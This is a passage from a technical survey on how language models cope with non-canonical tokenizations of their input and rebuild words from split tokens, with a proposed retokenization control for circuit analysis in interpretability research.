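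The garbled replies were still related to the requests. One user's request mentioned hosting guests at home, and the base model's reply included the words "haviin gauests at your hoome", so the model had evidently identified the topic.

To find out which part of fine-tuning helps, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B several times, changing one thing each time. The ordinary procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model could still do the task when training covered the request's tokens as well as the answer's, and when a plain "Question" and "Answer" layout replaced the chat markers. The score fell to 0.0698 when nothing marked where the request ended and the answer began. It was also low, at 0.181, when each training example was a single passage cut in two, with the first part as the user's turn and the rest as the reply.

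Training therefore seems to help when it presents the request and the answer as separate, marked turns. The layout alone is not enough, because the base models that wrote garbled replies also received a "Question" and "Answer" prompt.

Jain and colleagues saw a jump at the same stage when they tested OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced failures on retokenized prompts, but it also reduced them on canonical prompts, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may be a gain in general ability.

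### Split words that look like misspellings

Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model understand split words but treat them as misspellings. They think only the base model goes on to misspell words in its reply, because it has not learned to answer fluently regardless of how the request is written.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks using 500 common English words. In the first, the model had to repeat a word split into characters, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the model had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, such as "farmer" split into characters and "farme" in its canonical tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, so neither could reliably tell an unusual segmentation from a real spelling mistake.

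The repetition task invited corrections, so a model could score high either by reading the word normally or by repairing an apparent typo. In the misspelling task, a model that could not detect misspellings would also score about 50%. Anyone who repeats the misspelling task should include pairs in which both words are canonical.

A model that answers a retokenized prompt correctly may still not have processed it as ordinary text. It may have understood every word but represented the prompt as badly spelled. That could change the activity of components that respond to errors or writing style, including some in the circuit under study.

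### Base models do better when they only have to choose

Results for base models look much better when researchers compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the model write its own. Steger and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ten worked examples in canonical tokens, followed by a question with a segmentation drawn uniformly from T(x). They counted the answer option with the highest probability as the model's choice. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 71.3% on ARC-Easy, from 92.0% to 84.6% on COPA and from 81.4% to 79.5% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. The same model family produced nonsense when it had to write whole replies to character-level requests.

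Jain and colleagues also tested understanding without asking for a reply. They showed OLMo-2-7B-Instruct two copies of a passage, told it that the copies were identical, and measured how well it predicted the second copy, which always used the canonical tokenization. With no earlier copy, the model's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token) was about 2.5 nats, or a typical probability of 8%. With a retokenized first copy, surprisal fell to about 0.06 nats, or a typical probability of 94%. The model could therefore match almost every canonical token to the differently split text before it. This ability improved steadily across checkpoints saved during pretraining, so it does not depend on instruction tuning.

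Many circuit tasks resemble these tests, because they compare the logits of a few possible next tokens and need no written reply. A base model can therefore be suitable for the control even if its free writing becomes incoherent. The logit difference is not enough on its own, though, because after a prompt that looks misspelled, a base model may give most of its probability to a fragment or a misspelling of "Mary". "Mary" could then keep its usual margin over "John" even though both have become unlikely. Also recording the probability of the right answer would reveal this.

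### Results in other languages

Robustness in English does not fully carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks, sampling segmentations uniformly from T(x). They report losses relative to the canonical score, so a 10% loss means 90% retention.

| Model | Average loss, random | Average loss, character-level |
| --- | --- | --- |
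| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.3% on average in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, about half as much as here. Language is probably only part of the reason, since the tasks also differ and uniform sampling can cross canonical boundaries. But Ghosh and Jyothi's results also suggest that language matters. On science questions, Qwen3-8B stayed near its canonical accuracy in English even at high length ratios, but its accuracy clearly declined in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma's accuracy fell a great deal in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque.

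For English science questions, the odds of a correct answer after retokenization were about 30 times higher if the model had answered the canonical version correctly. The model was more likely to fail on questions that the tokenizer normally splits into many tokens per word. The same tendency was strong in Chinese but weak in Basque and Italian.

Extra length explains only part of the losses. When Ghosh and Jyothi used segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one, accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. In English it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9%, and in French it rose slightly. They conclude that the changed boundaries themselves lower accuracy, which fits the Hungarian and Arabic figures better than the English and French ones. For English, a segmentation close to the canonical length looks like a particularly safe starting point.

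A model's score can also fall only slightly because retokenization barely changed the input. At character level, Qwen3-8B fell only from 54.3% to 52.8% in Gujarati, but its tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters. Gemma-3-12B, whose tokenizer uses longer Gujarati tokens, fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Results in Chinese are better evidence of robustness. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct dropped by only 3.6 points on a Chinese knowledge test and 2 points on Chinese maths problems.

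The studies disagree about whether retokenization hurts performance more on short-answer or multiple-choice questions. All three of Zheng and colleagues' models did better on short-answer tasks. Under random refinement, Llama's retention was 90.3% on those tasks and 85.6% on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing a longer answer helps because the model's output is in canonical tokens, which gives it more and more normally tokenized text to work from.

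Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite. In averages calculated from their figures, Qwen3-8B lost 16.0% on short-answer tasks and 9.1% on multiple choice under random retokenization, and the other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. But under character-level tokenization, Gemma lost more on multiple choice (23.1%) than on short answers (16.6%). They had only two short-answer tasks, and in one of them the model had to extract the answer from the retokenized passage. Guessing also raises the multiple-choice scores in both studies. Answer format is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can still do a particular task.

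### Tasks that retokenization makes easier

Retokenization sometimes improves performance. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected a different segmentation to help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it helped in all of them.

| Task | Segmentation | Canonical accuracy | Retokenized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count a letter in a word | character-level | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell an acronym | character-level | 49.7% | 57.4% |
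| Choose the right description of some code | character-level | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | digits grouped from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result is the largest and the easiest to understand. The tokenizer usually groups digits from the left, so the token "849" is a count of tens of millions at the start of 8492079913 but of millions at the start of a nine-digit number. Grouping from the right removes this ambiguity without adding tokens, so the improvement cannot come from a longer input.

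*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) had already found a similar effect by adding commas to numbers, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right instead of the left. GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Adding commas changes the string, so this is not retokenization, and the commas may also help for other reasons. Singh and Strouse also found that the accuracy gap between the two groupings was smaller in larger models.

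Tasks such as letter counting need separate treatment because retokenizing the prompt may change the computation they require. To count the letters in a single-token word, the model has to recall the spelling it has learned for that token. If the prompt gives each letter its own token, the model can skip this step, and components that retrieve spellings could become inactive even if the researcher described them correctly. A higher score with the retokenized prompt than with the canonical one shows that the model can do the task, but not that it should use the same circuit.

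It is also hard to predict which tasks retokenization will help. On CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling and other manipulations of words and letters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when its input was split into characters. Steger and colleagues found that random segmentation reduced the base model's accuracy on a set of letter and word puzzles from 83.9% to 70.3%. The gain on code descriptions has a less clear explanation than the gain on arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that the model may benefit from more direct access to the characters.

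### One prompt, many segmentations

A model may solve a prompt under one segmentation and fail under another. Jain and colleagues measured this variation in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They ran many segmentations of each prompt and always took the most probable next token, so any difference between the answers came from the segmentation. Their measure, pass@retok(k), is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen segmentations leads to a correct answer. If c out of n segmentations succeed, then

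pass@retok(k) = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

Suppose two of four segmentations succeed and k is 2. Only one of the six possible pairs contains no success, so pass@retok(2) is 5/6, compared with a 1/2 chance of success for a single segmentation.

On programming and maths problems, pass@retok rose with k, then began to level off. Retokenization made HumanEval problems harder on average, and sampling varied answers from the canonical prompt worked better at every k. But some individual problems became easier, and a few were solvable only with retokenized prompts. Prompts with real typos also did better than retokenized ones on HumanEval, but the comparison is loose because, to make the typos, Jain and colleagues changed only one letter in each affected token and left the code in the prompt unchanged.

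Success can depend on finding a rare segmentation. For five HumanEval problems, Jain and colleagues tried 256 segmentations each. Only 20 of the 1,280 led to a working program, 13 of them on one problem. Starting from the successful segmentations, they then joined tokens one merge at a time and kept each change that still gave a working program. This produced 459 more successes, all on three of the problems.

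These results make pass@retok with a large k unsuitable for checking a model before circuit analysis. A model that fails on 29 segmentations and succeeds on the thirtieth would count as a success at k = 30, although it normally cannot do the task. The share of segmentations on which the model succeeds, c/n, is a better measure and equals pass@retok(1).

### A rule for passing the check

There is no agreed threshold for how well the model must do the task on retokenized prompts, so the researcher should set one before examining the circuit. A reasonable rule is that the model passes if its margin above chance is at least 90% of its margin with the canonical tokenization. The canonical score must itself be well above chance. The test should use the same prompts and measure as the original circuit study, and average over 20 or 30 segmentations of each prompt where that many exist.

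Chance is zero for a logit difference, so GPT-2 small, which averages 3.56 on IOI with canonical tokenization, would need an average of at least 3.2 after retokenization. On ARC-Easy at character level, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would pass comfortably, while Llama-3.1-8B, at 68%, would fail. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who has to accept a lower one should report the retention next to every result about the circuit.

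A model that passes on average will still fail on some prompts. The cleanest comparison uses only the prompts it answers correctly in both runs, provided the researcher reports how many this excludes. If it excludes a large share, the remaining prompts may be unusually easy, and the results may not generalize to the rest.

When the model fails the task, a smaller change to the tokenization, such as splitting only one word or lowering the length ratio, may make the test usable. Retokenized worked examples can also help. In Steger and colleagues' letter and word puzzles, retokenizing the ten examples before the question raised the base model's accuracy on retokenized questions from 70.3% to 81.7%. If a test uses such examples, the canonical run should include the same ones.

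Fine-tuning on varied segmentations can help more. Llama-3.2-1B lost 29.8 points under random segmentation after Steger and colleagues fine-tuned it on canonical puzzles, but almost nothing after they fine-tuned it on puzzles with many random splits. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the circuit in the new model may not be the one the researcher set out to test. If the original model fails even when only one word is split, the control cannot test the circuit on that task.

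## How models rebuild words from split tokens

Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into [n, ort, he, astern], and none of these tokens means "north" or "east". Ordinary text is full of such words, so a language model has to learn to combine fragments even if nobody retokenizes its input. This process, called detokenization, takes place mostly in the early and middle layers. It probably explains why models can handle retokenized prompts. It also affects in which layers a researcher can expect two segmentations of the same text to have similar representations.

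Suppose a prompt contains the word "poor" split into the tokens [po, or]. In the early layers, attention heads copy information from "po" into the residual stream at "or". MLP layers combine it with the information about "or", and the stream comes to resemble the one that the single token "poor" would have produced. Later layers can then use the word by attending to that position. The whole word cannot form before the last fragment, because the model processes text from left to right and "po" could still be the start of "police".

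### Finding the word at its last fragment

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last fragment comes to represent the whole word. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text, split each at random into two to five tokens, and gave the model the 100 preceding tokens as context. For example, "cats" became [ca, ts].

Kaplan and colleagues then used the logit lens, which compares an intermediate state with a vector for every vocabulary entry and picks the closest match. The usual version uses the output vectors, which the model uses to score the next token. Kaplan and colleagues instead used the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, to find out which word the model had just processed.

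In Llama-2-7B, matches with the original word became more common after the fourth layer and peaked at more than 80% of words around layer 15. They then declined, possibly because the state was turning into a prediction of the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the closest match was correct in at least one layer. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed a similar pattern.

The same test on misspelled words gave a lower peak, about 40%, at around the same depth. This suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for unusual splits and typos, but recovers the word about twice as often when the letters are intact.

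Words without a single token need a different test because they have no vocabulary entry to match. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state from such a word's last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't cover every word.

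To check that the model was recognizing words and not just common fragments, they also made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words while keeping typical word endings at the end. A simple classifier trained on the last token's state distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% with the second-to-last token of longer words, so most of the evidence that a word is present appears only once the word is complete.

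### What attention and the MLP layers contribute

Attention to earlier fragments is strongest near the start of the network. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention in Llama-2-7B for 5,571 words that the tokenizer normally splits in two. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first more than a single-token word attended to whatever came before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the second token attended less.

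Attention weights alone don't show what information moves, so *Inside the LLM Word Factory* uses activation patching on pairs of artificially split words. It scores each split by its canonicity. This is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last fragment and the residual stream at the same word's single token, both measured two layers before the end. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

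In one set of 6,409 word pairs, both words in each pair end in the same token. For example, Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from [po, or], with a canonicity of 0.91, but "error" badly from [err, or], at 0.48. The researchers copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved the state at "or" toward "poor". On average, this patch closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a successful one, more than patching any other single component.

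In another 6,254 pairs, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", the first token is the same and the second differs. The attention patch closed only 1% of the gap in these pairs, because attention carried nearly the same information in both runs. Patching the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with information about the last token.

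Two controls support this reading. The first patched in the attention output from an unrelated word, which had almost no effect on how often the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word. The real patch raised that rate from 3.5% to 27.6%. The second control used ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no rebuilding. On a measure that suits both cases, the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words.

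To test the MLP layers, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into [eat, ing], found the MLP outputs that the logit lens decoded as the full word, and set those outputs to zero. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

That test is partly circular, because it removes whatever looks like the word and then checks whether the state still looks like the word. A second test measured the model's behaviour by asking it to name the capital of a country whose name was split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered its accuracy from 88% to 74%, while removing the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

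The studies disagree about how the MLP layers rebuild words, though the control doesn't depend on which account is right. Kaplan and colleagues describe the step as retrieving the word from memory, but they allow that a word may be a blend of several stored vectors. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* argues against a discrete lookup. When the researchers multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. But they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it. Adding a retrieved vector in gradually larger amounts could also have a gradual effect, so the result is weak evidence against retrieval.

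### Good and bad splits of the same word

How a word is split strongly affects how well the model rebuilds it. The table shows four words for which *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found both a very good and a very bad split in Llama-2-7B. "Shared predictions" is the share of the model's five most likely next tokens that match those for the intact word.

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Shared predictions | Bad split | Canonicity | Shared predictions |
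| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shown | [sh, own] | 0.96 | 80% | [show, n] | 0.29 | 0% |
| median | [med, ian] | 0.92 | 40% | [media, n] | 0.26 | 0% |
| gender | [g, ender] | 0.98 | 100% | [ge, nder] | 0.36 | 20% |
| cried | [c, ried] | 0.92 | 80% | [cr, ied] | 0.29 | 0% |

A split that looks sensible to a reader can work badly for the model. Splitting "shown" into [show, n] keeps the verb whole, but the model's most likely next token is "ights", as though the "n" began the word "nights". After [advance, d], it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet".

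These are extreme cases, and each word appeared without a surrounding sentence, but the pattern holds across the whole pool of splits. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. If a circuit fails on "shown" when it is split as [show, n], the likely cause is that the circuit never received the word.

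Researchers can screen for such failures early in the network. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* builds a probe from the difference between the average layer-2 states of the best-rebuilt and worst-rebuilt fifths of splits. The probe's AUROC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for words alone and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of splits made the task easier, so the probe would do worse on a typical split.

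Low canonicity shows that the state differs from the one for the intact word. The model might still represent the word in another way, so it is best to check its predictions as well.

### What the last fragment loses

As the model builds a representation of the whole word, information about the individual tokens seems to fade. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict nearby tokens from the hidden state at a single position. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each target (the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one). The training sample had 428,000 tokens.

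They tested the probes on factual statements that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. At the last token of a multi-token subject such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in predicting that token and the ones before it fell sharply across the early layers. Accuracy did not fall as sharply at other tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still predict the token before it almost every time. Accuracy showed the same sharp drop at the last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles.

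Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a word. If so, the identity of the last fragment may not be available to later components at that position. Their evidence is indirect, however, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is still present in a form it can't detect. They also tested words and names that the tokenizer normally splits, not words split artificially.

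They turned the effect into an erasure score, ψ, for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n).

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every t from p to q, with i equal to −1 and −2. Each term is added if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside. For a two-token word, the score therefore rises if both of the word's tokens become harder to decode from the second token's state, and falls if the text before the word becomes harder to decode from either token's state.

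The score can find examples of rebuilt words but is a poor test of whether a model has rebuilt a particular one. In the Wikipedia articles, it identified 1,808 distinct sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. These covered only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names. Its vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, and many of its high-scoring sequences were longer phrases or pieces of code.

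### Reading first-layer attention from the weights

All of these methods run the model on chosen inputs. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead worked out part of the process from the weights of GPT-2 small, the model in the IOI study. In its first layer, the input at position i is the sum of a token vector e_i and a position vector p_i. A head's raw score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is then

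s_ij = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j,

where W and b come from the head's weights and σ is the amount by which the model rescales each input. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j), depends on the two tokens and hardly at all on where they stand, so it measures how strongly one token draws attention to another.

For the current token "iens", head 7's two highest values among all 50,257 vocabulary entries are for " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues compared the values with how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Head 7 had the best average AUROC, at 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly gives high values to copies of the current token, which doesn't help join different fragments.

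Of the two terms that depend only on position, one rises steadily toward the current position and the other oscillates. Their sum is largest for nearby tokens, so the first layer tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word.

This may help less with artificial splits. The tokenizer normally merges [J, ohn] into "John", so that pair of tokens would rarely, if ever, have appeared in GPT-2's training data, and the weights may link them only weakly. A researcher can calculate the token term for a proposed split before running the model, but the result is only a guide because the analysis covers just the first layer. The analysis also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already whole words.

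### Word recovery from single characters

Yang and colleagues studied detokenization of character-level input, which they call word recovery. At each character position and layer, they multiply the hidden state h by the matrix of input embeddings and keep the five highest-scoring tokens. Let P be the set of all tokens that appear in any of these lists at layer ℓ, and T the set of distinct tokens in the canonical version of the prompt. The recovery score is

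R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

If a prompt has 20 distinct canonical tokens and 14 of them turn up somewhere in the lists, R is 70%.

The three main models reached their highest scores in different ways. Gemma-2-9B recovered most tokens in its early layers and kept them. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter early on, then most of the rest in a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose more gradually and peaked at little more than half. The curves had similar shapes when Yang and colleagues used random refinements instead of splitting words into characters.

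To test whether the models use the recovered words, they removed each canonical token's direction from the states at its characters. For a token t with output vector w, the update is

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w,

where ⟨h, w⟩ is the dot product of h and w. They applied it from a chosen layer through to the last one and measured accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Starting in the early layers caused a large drop. Starting later had less and less effect, until it made almost no difference.

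Llama-3.2-3B gave the most informative result. Removing the directions starting in the early layers, where only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable, badly damaged its accuracy. Starting the removal after the later rise in recovery did not. The early recoveries seem to matter for the answer, while many of the later ones are not needed.

Another intervention blocked attention between characters of the same canonical token. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models. Accuracy also fell sharply when the blocking began in the early layers, and much less when it began later. The work on split words also found that most of the exchange between fragments happens near the start of the network.

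### Problems with the recovery evidence

The recovery score counts a token even if it appears in the wrong place, such as "gas" in the list for a character of another word. When Yang and colleagues accepted a token only at its own characters, scores were slightly lower but the overall pattern was the same. Including canonical tokens that are already single characters, such as punctuation marks, also inflates R, because these tokens need no rebuilding.

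The removal formula is exact only if w has length 1, and Yang and colleagues do not mention rescaling the vectors. If the length is c, the update leaves 1 − c² of the original component. A length of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of it. A length of 2 would reverse the component and triple its size, adding a strong disturbance instead of removing information. Dividing by the squared length, as in h − (⟨h, w⟩ / ‖w‖²) w, avoids this problem, and their code may do so.

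The method finds words with the input embeddings but removes them with the output vectors. Gemma-2-9B uses the same vectors for both, so the difference doesn't matter there. Qwen2.5-7B has two separate sets, so the method removed a different direction from the one in which it had found the word.

The attention mask has a similar problem because, as written, it blocks every link between positions in the same token, including the link from each character to itself. Some of the damage could come from characters losing access to their own information rather than from being unable to combine.

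Control interventions would help settle these questions, but Yang and colleagues report no runs with a random direction or a random mask of the same size. Their closest check is a single character-level prompt that asks for the capital of France. Blocking attention within "France" cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18 and raised Rome to 0.17 and Berlin to 0.12. The model still gave substantial probability to capital cities, so the mask had not broken it altogether. But one prompt can't show how much damage an equally large mask elsewhere would do. A stronger control would block the same number of attention links between characters of neighbouring words.

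Recovery also does not explain which models lose the least accuracy when words are split. The table lists each model's highest recovery score in any layer and the percentage points of accuracy it loses when the input changes from canonical to character-level tokenization.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B recovery | Loss | Qwen2.5-7B recovery | Loss | Llama-3.2-3B recovery | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
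| ARC-Easy | 96.8% | 3.5 | 53.8% | 2.3 | 69.9% | 35.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 4.0 | 55.4% | 4.0 | 71.2% | 33.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4% | 5.9 | 51.1% | 9.1 | 55.9% | 33.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 95.7% | 7.8 | 51.6% | 8.2 | 58.6% | 30.8 |

Qwen recovers fewer tokens than Llama on every benchmark but loses far less accuracy. This may be partly because most of Llama's recovery comes too late in the network to help. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, stronger recovery in the early layers is associated with smaller losses. Timing doesn't explain everything, though, since Mistral-7B has a recovery curve much like Qwen2.5-7B's but loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy.

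The score may also miss words that Qwen has rebuilt. It detects 86% of Qwen's two-character tokens but 39% of those with five or more characters. Qwen answers so well that it has presumably rebuilt most of the longer words, perhaps in a form that doesn't resemble its input embeddings. A low recovery score is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to rebuild a word, and scores from different model families are hard to compare.

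### How pretraining reduces the effect of a new segmentation

Jain and colleagues followed the effect of retokenization through OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. At each saved checkpoint, they ran programming prompts in their canonical form and in many random refinements, with each token having a 50% chance of going through the splitter. For each refinement μ, they calculated the displacement at the prompt's last token,

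x = h(μ) − h(canonical),

separately for each layer. They then took the length of the average displacement and the variance around that average. The average picks up a shift that different segmentations share. If half of them pushed the state one way and half pushed it equally far the other way, the average would be zero, but the variance would be large.

Both measures fell substantially during pretraining but did not reach zero. The model learned to bring different segmentations of a prompt closer together, even though almost all of its training text was tokenized canonically. Results for typos followed a similar course, so pretraining seems to make the model more tolerant of damaged or unusual input in general, and the model may not have learned anything specific to tokenization.

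The exception was the final layer, where the average displacement grew. In OLMo-2-7B, the state that Jain and colleagues label layer 32 is just the layer 31 state after a normalization step, which rescales the vector and multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. Some of the growth could therefore be a change of scale, but it may still affect the output, because the model calculates its logits from this last state.

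A measure that ignores vector length would help to separate these possibilities. Steger and colleagues use one for single words. They scale the canonical and retokenized states to length 1 at each layer, then take the distance between them:

d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h_c/‖h_c‖ ‖.

The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. It is averaged over the 1,000 most common English words, with 50 random segmentations of each.

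The drop in agreement at the end also appears in *TokDrift* (2025), which compares hidden states before and after rewriting code in ways that change its tokens. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and fell again at the last one. The rewriting changed the text as well as the token boundaries, so this is weaker evidence about retokenization, but the paper used cosine similarity, which vector length does not affect.

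Jain and colleagues measured displacement at the last token of a prompt, which carries information about the whole prompt, so the displacement does not directly measure detokenization. It could shrink because the model rebuilds individual words better, or because later layers respond less to the remaining differences.

### Learning to read split words before learning to answer them

A model has to rebuild the words in a request to understand it, but it also has to decide what kind of text should follow. These are different abilities, so gradual learning in pretraining is compatible with the finding that base models answer character-level requests with garbled text while instruction-tuned models answer fluently.

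Pretraining directly rewards the ability to rebuild words from fragments, because tokenizers often split rare words and names. OLMo-2-7B kept getting better at predicting a passage from a retokenized copy even after its predictions without the copy had stopped improving, so the gain did not come only from better prediction in general.

Pretraining also teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, so if a request looks badly spelled, it is reasonable for the model to predict a badly spelled continuation. Fine-tuning on separate turns, which Zheng and colleagues found to be important, seems to change this.

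On this account, instruction tuning mostly changes what the model does with words it can already rebuild. The jump in programming scores after supervised fine-tuning is consistent with this, because scores rose on canonical prompts too. Fine-tuning might also improve detokenization itself. Measuring canonicity on the same splits before and after fine-tuning would test this directly. Distinguishing between rebuilding a word and using it is useful for circuit research, because a base model that writes nonsense may still pass a complete word to the circuit.

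### Where two segmentations should meet

When "poor" is retokenized as [po, or], the states for the two versions should differ in the first layers, because the model is still working with different tokens. If the model detokenizes, the state at "or" should come to resemble the state at "poor" at some later layer. The state at "po" has nothing to converge with, because the canonical run has no corresponding position.

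Models rebuild words at different depths. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* measures this depth by copying the whole residual stream at the last fragment from a successful run into a failed one. The table gives the first layer at which this copying closes at least 80% of the gap between the two runs for two-token splits. By that layer, the last fragment's position has most of the information the model needs to complete the word.

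| Model | Layers | How it encodes position | First layer at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | rotary | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | rotary | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | rotary | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | learned | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 |

Among the 12 models in the study, the depth of detokenization depends on how the model encodes position, not on its size, tokenizer or training data. Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention heads direct access to the distance between two tokens. With learned position vectors, a head must compute from two separate positions that one token comes just before another. The researchers suggest that this extra computation spreads detokenization over more layers, but they haven't tested the explanation.

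These depths are much shallower than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues could read the most words from Llama-2-7B. The two tests measure different stages. By layer 2, the last fragment's state usually has enough information for later layers to finish the word, but it takes longer to resemble the word's own embedding. A component that reads from layer 3 may therefore receive a usable state that is still quite different from the one it gets in the canonical run.

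Models need more layers to rebuild a word that is split into more tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the 80% point is at layer 2 for two tokens, layer 5 for three or four, and layer 6 for six. In BLOOM-7B1, it is at layer 5 for two tokens and layer 17 for four. Each middle token passes information along mainly within a window of two or three layers, and this window starts about one layer later for each successive token. Character-level tokenization of a long word could take even more layers, but the study didn't test words split into more than six tokens.

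GPT-2 small is not among the 12 models. The weight analysis shows that its first layer already favours nearby, related tokens, but this doesn't mean that the layer has rebuilt a word. In GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the last fragment's state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. If GPT-2 small also took until layer 7 to rebuild a split name, more than half of its 12 layers would run before the name was ready, and components in the first half might never receive the whole name.

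Researchers need to measure the depth at which a split word's state converges with its canonical state for the model, words and splits in their experiment. A simple way is to compare, layer by layer, the state at the word's last fragment with the state at the last token of its canonical tokenization. The comparison also needs a baseline from unrelated words, because states in the same layer can be fairly similar whatever the word. The split has converged where its similarity to the right word is clearly above that baseline and has stopped rising. The last layer is a poor place to check for convergence, since the states may have moved apart again by then.

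## Comparing a circuit across segmentations

Once the model has passed the performance check on retokenized prompts, the researcher can run three tests on the circuit. The faithfulness test takes the circuit found on canonical prompts and runs it alone on a new segmentation. The discovery test searches for a circuit from scratch on retokenized prompts. Cross-segmentation patching copies the model's internal state at the end of a word from a run on one segmentation into a run on another. These tests can give conflicting results, and they all depend on choices the researcher should make before seeing any retokenized results.

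### What to fix on canonical prompts

The researcher uses only canonical prompts to settle the circuit's edges (the connections between components), the ablation method, the metric and the pass mark. If these stay open, the researcher may be tempted to respond to a low retokenized score by enlarging the circuit or changing the ablation until the score rises. The prompts used to find the circuit should also be separate from those used to test it. For each condition in their study of copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 sequences to find the circuit, 225 to choose the settings and 225 for the final scores.

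Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of a model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. This standard is sensible for the canonical circuit. The retokenized circuit has no agreed standard, but 80% of the canonical circuit's faithfulness is a workable threshold.

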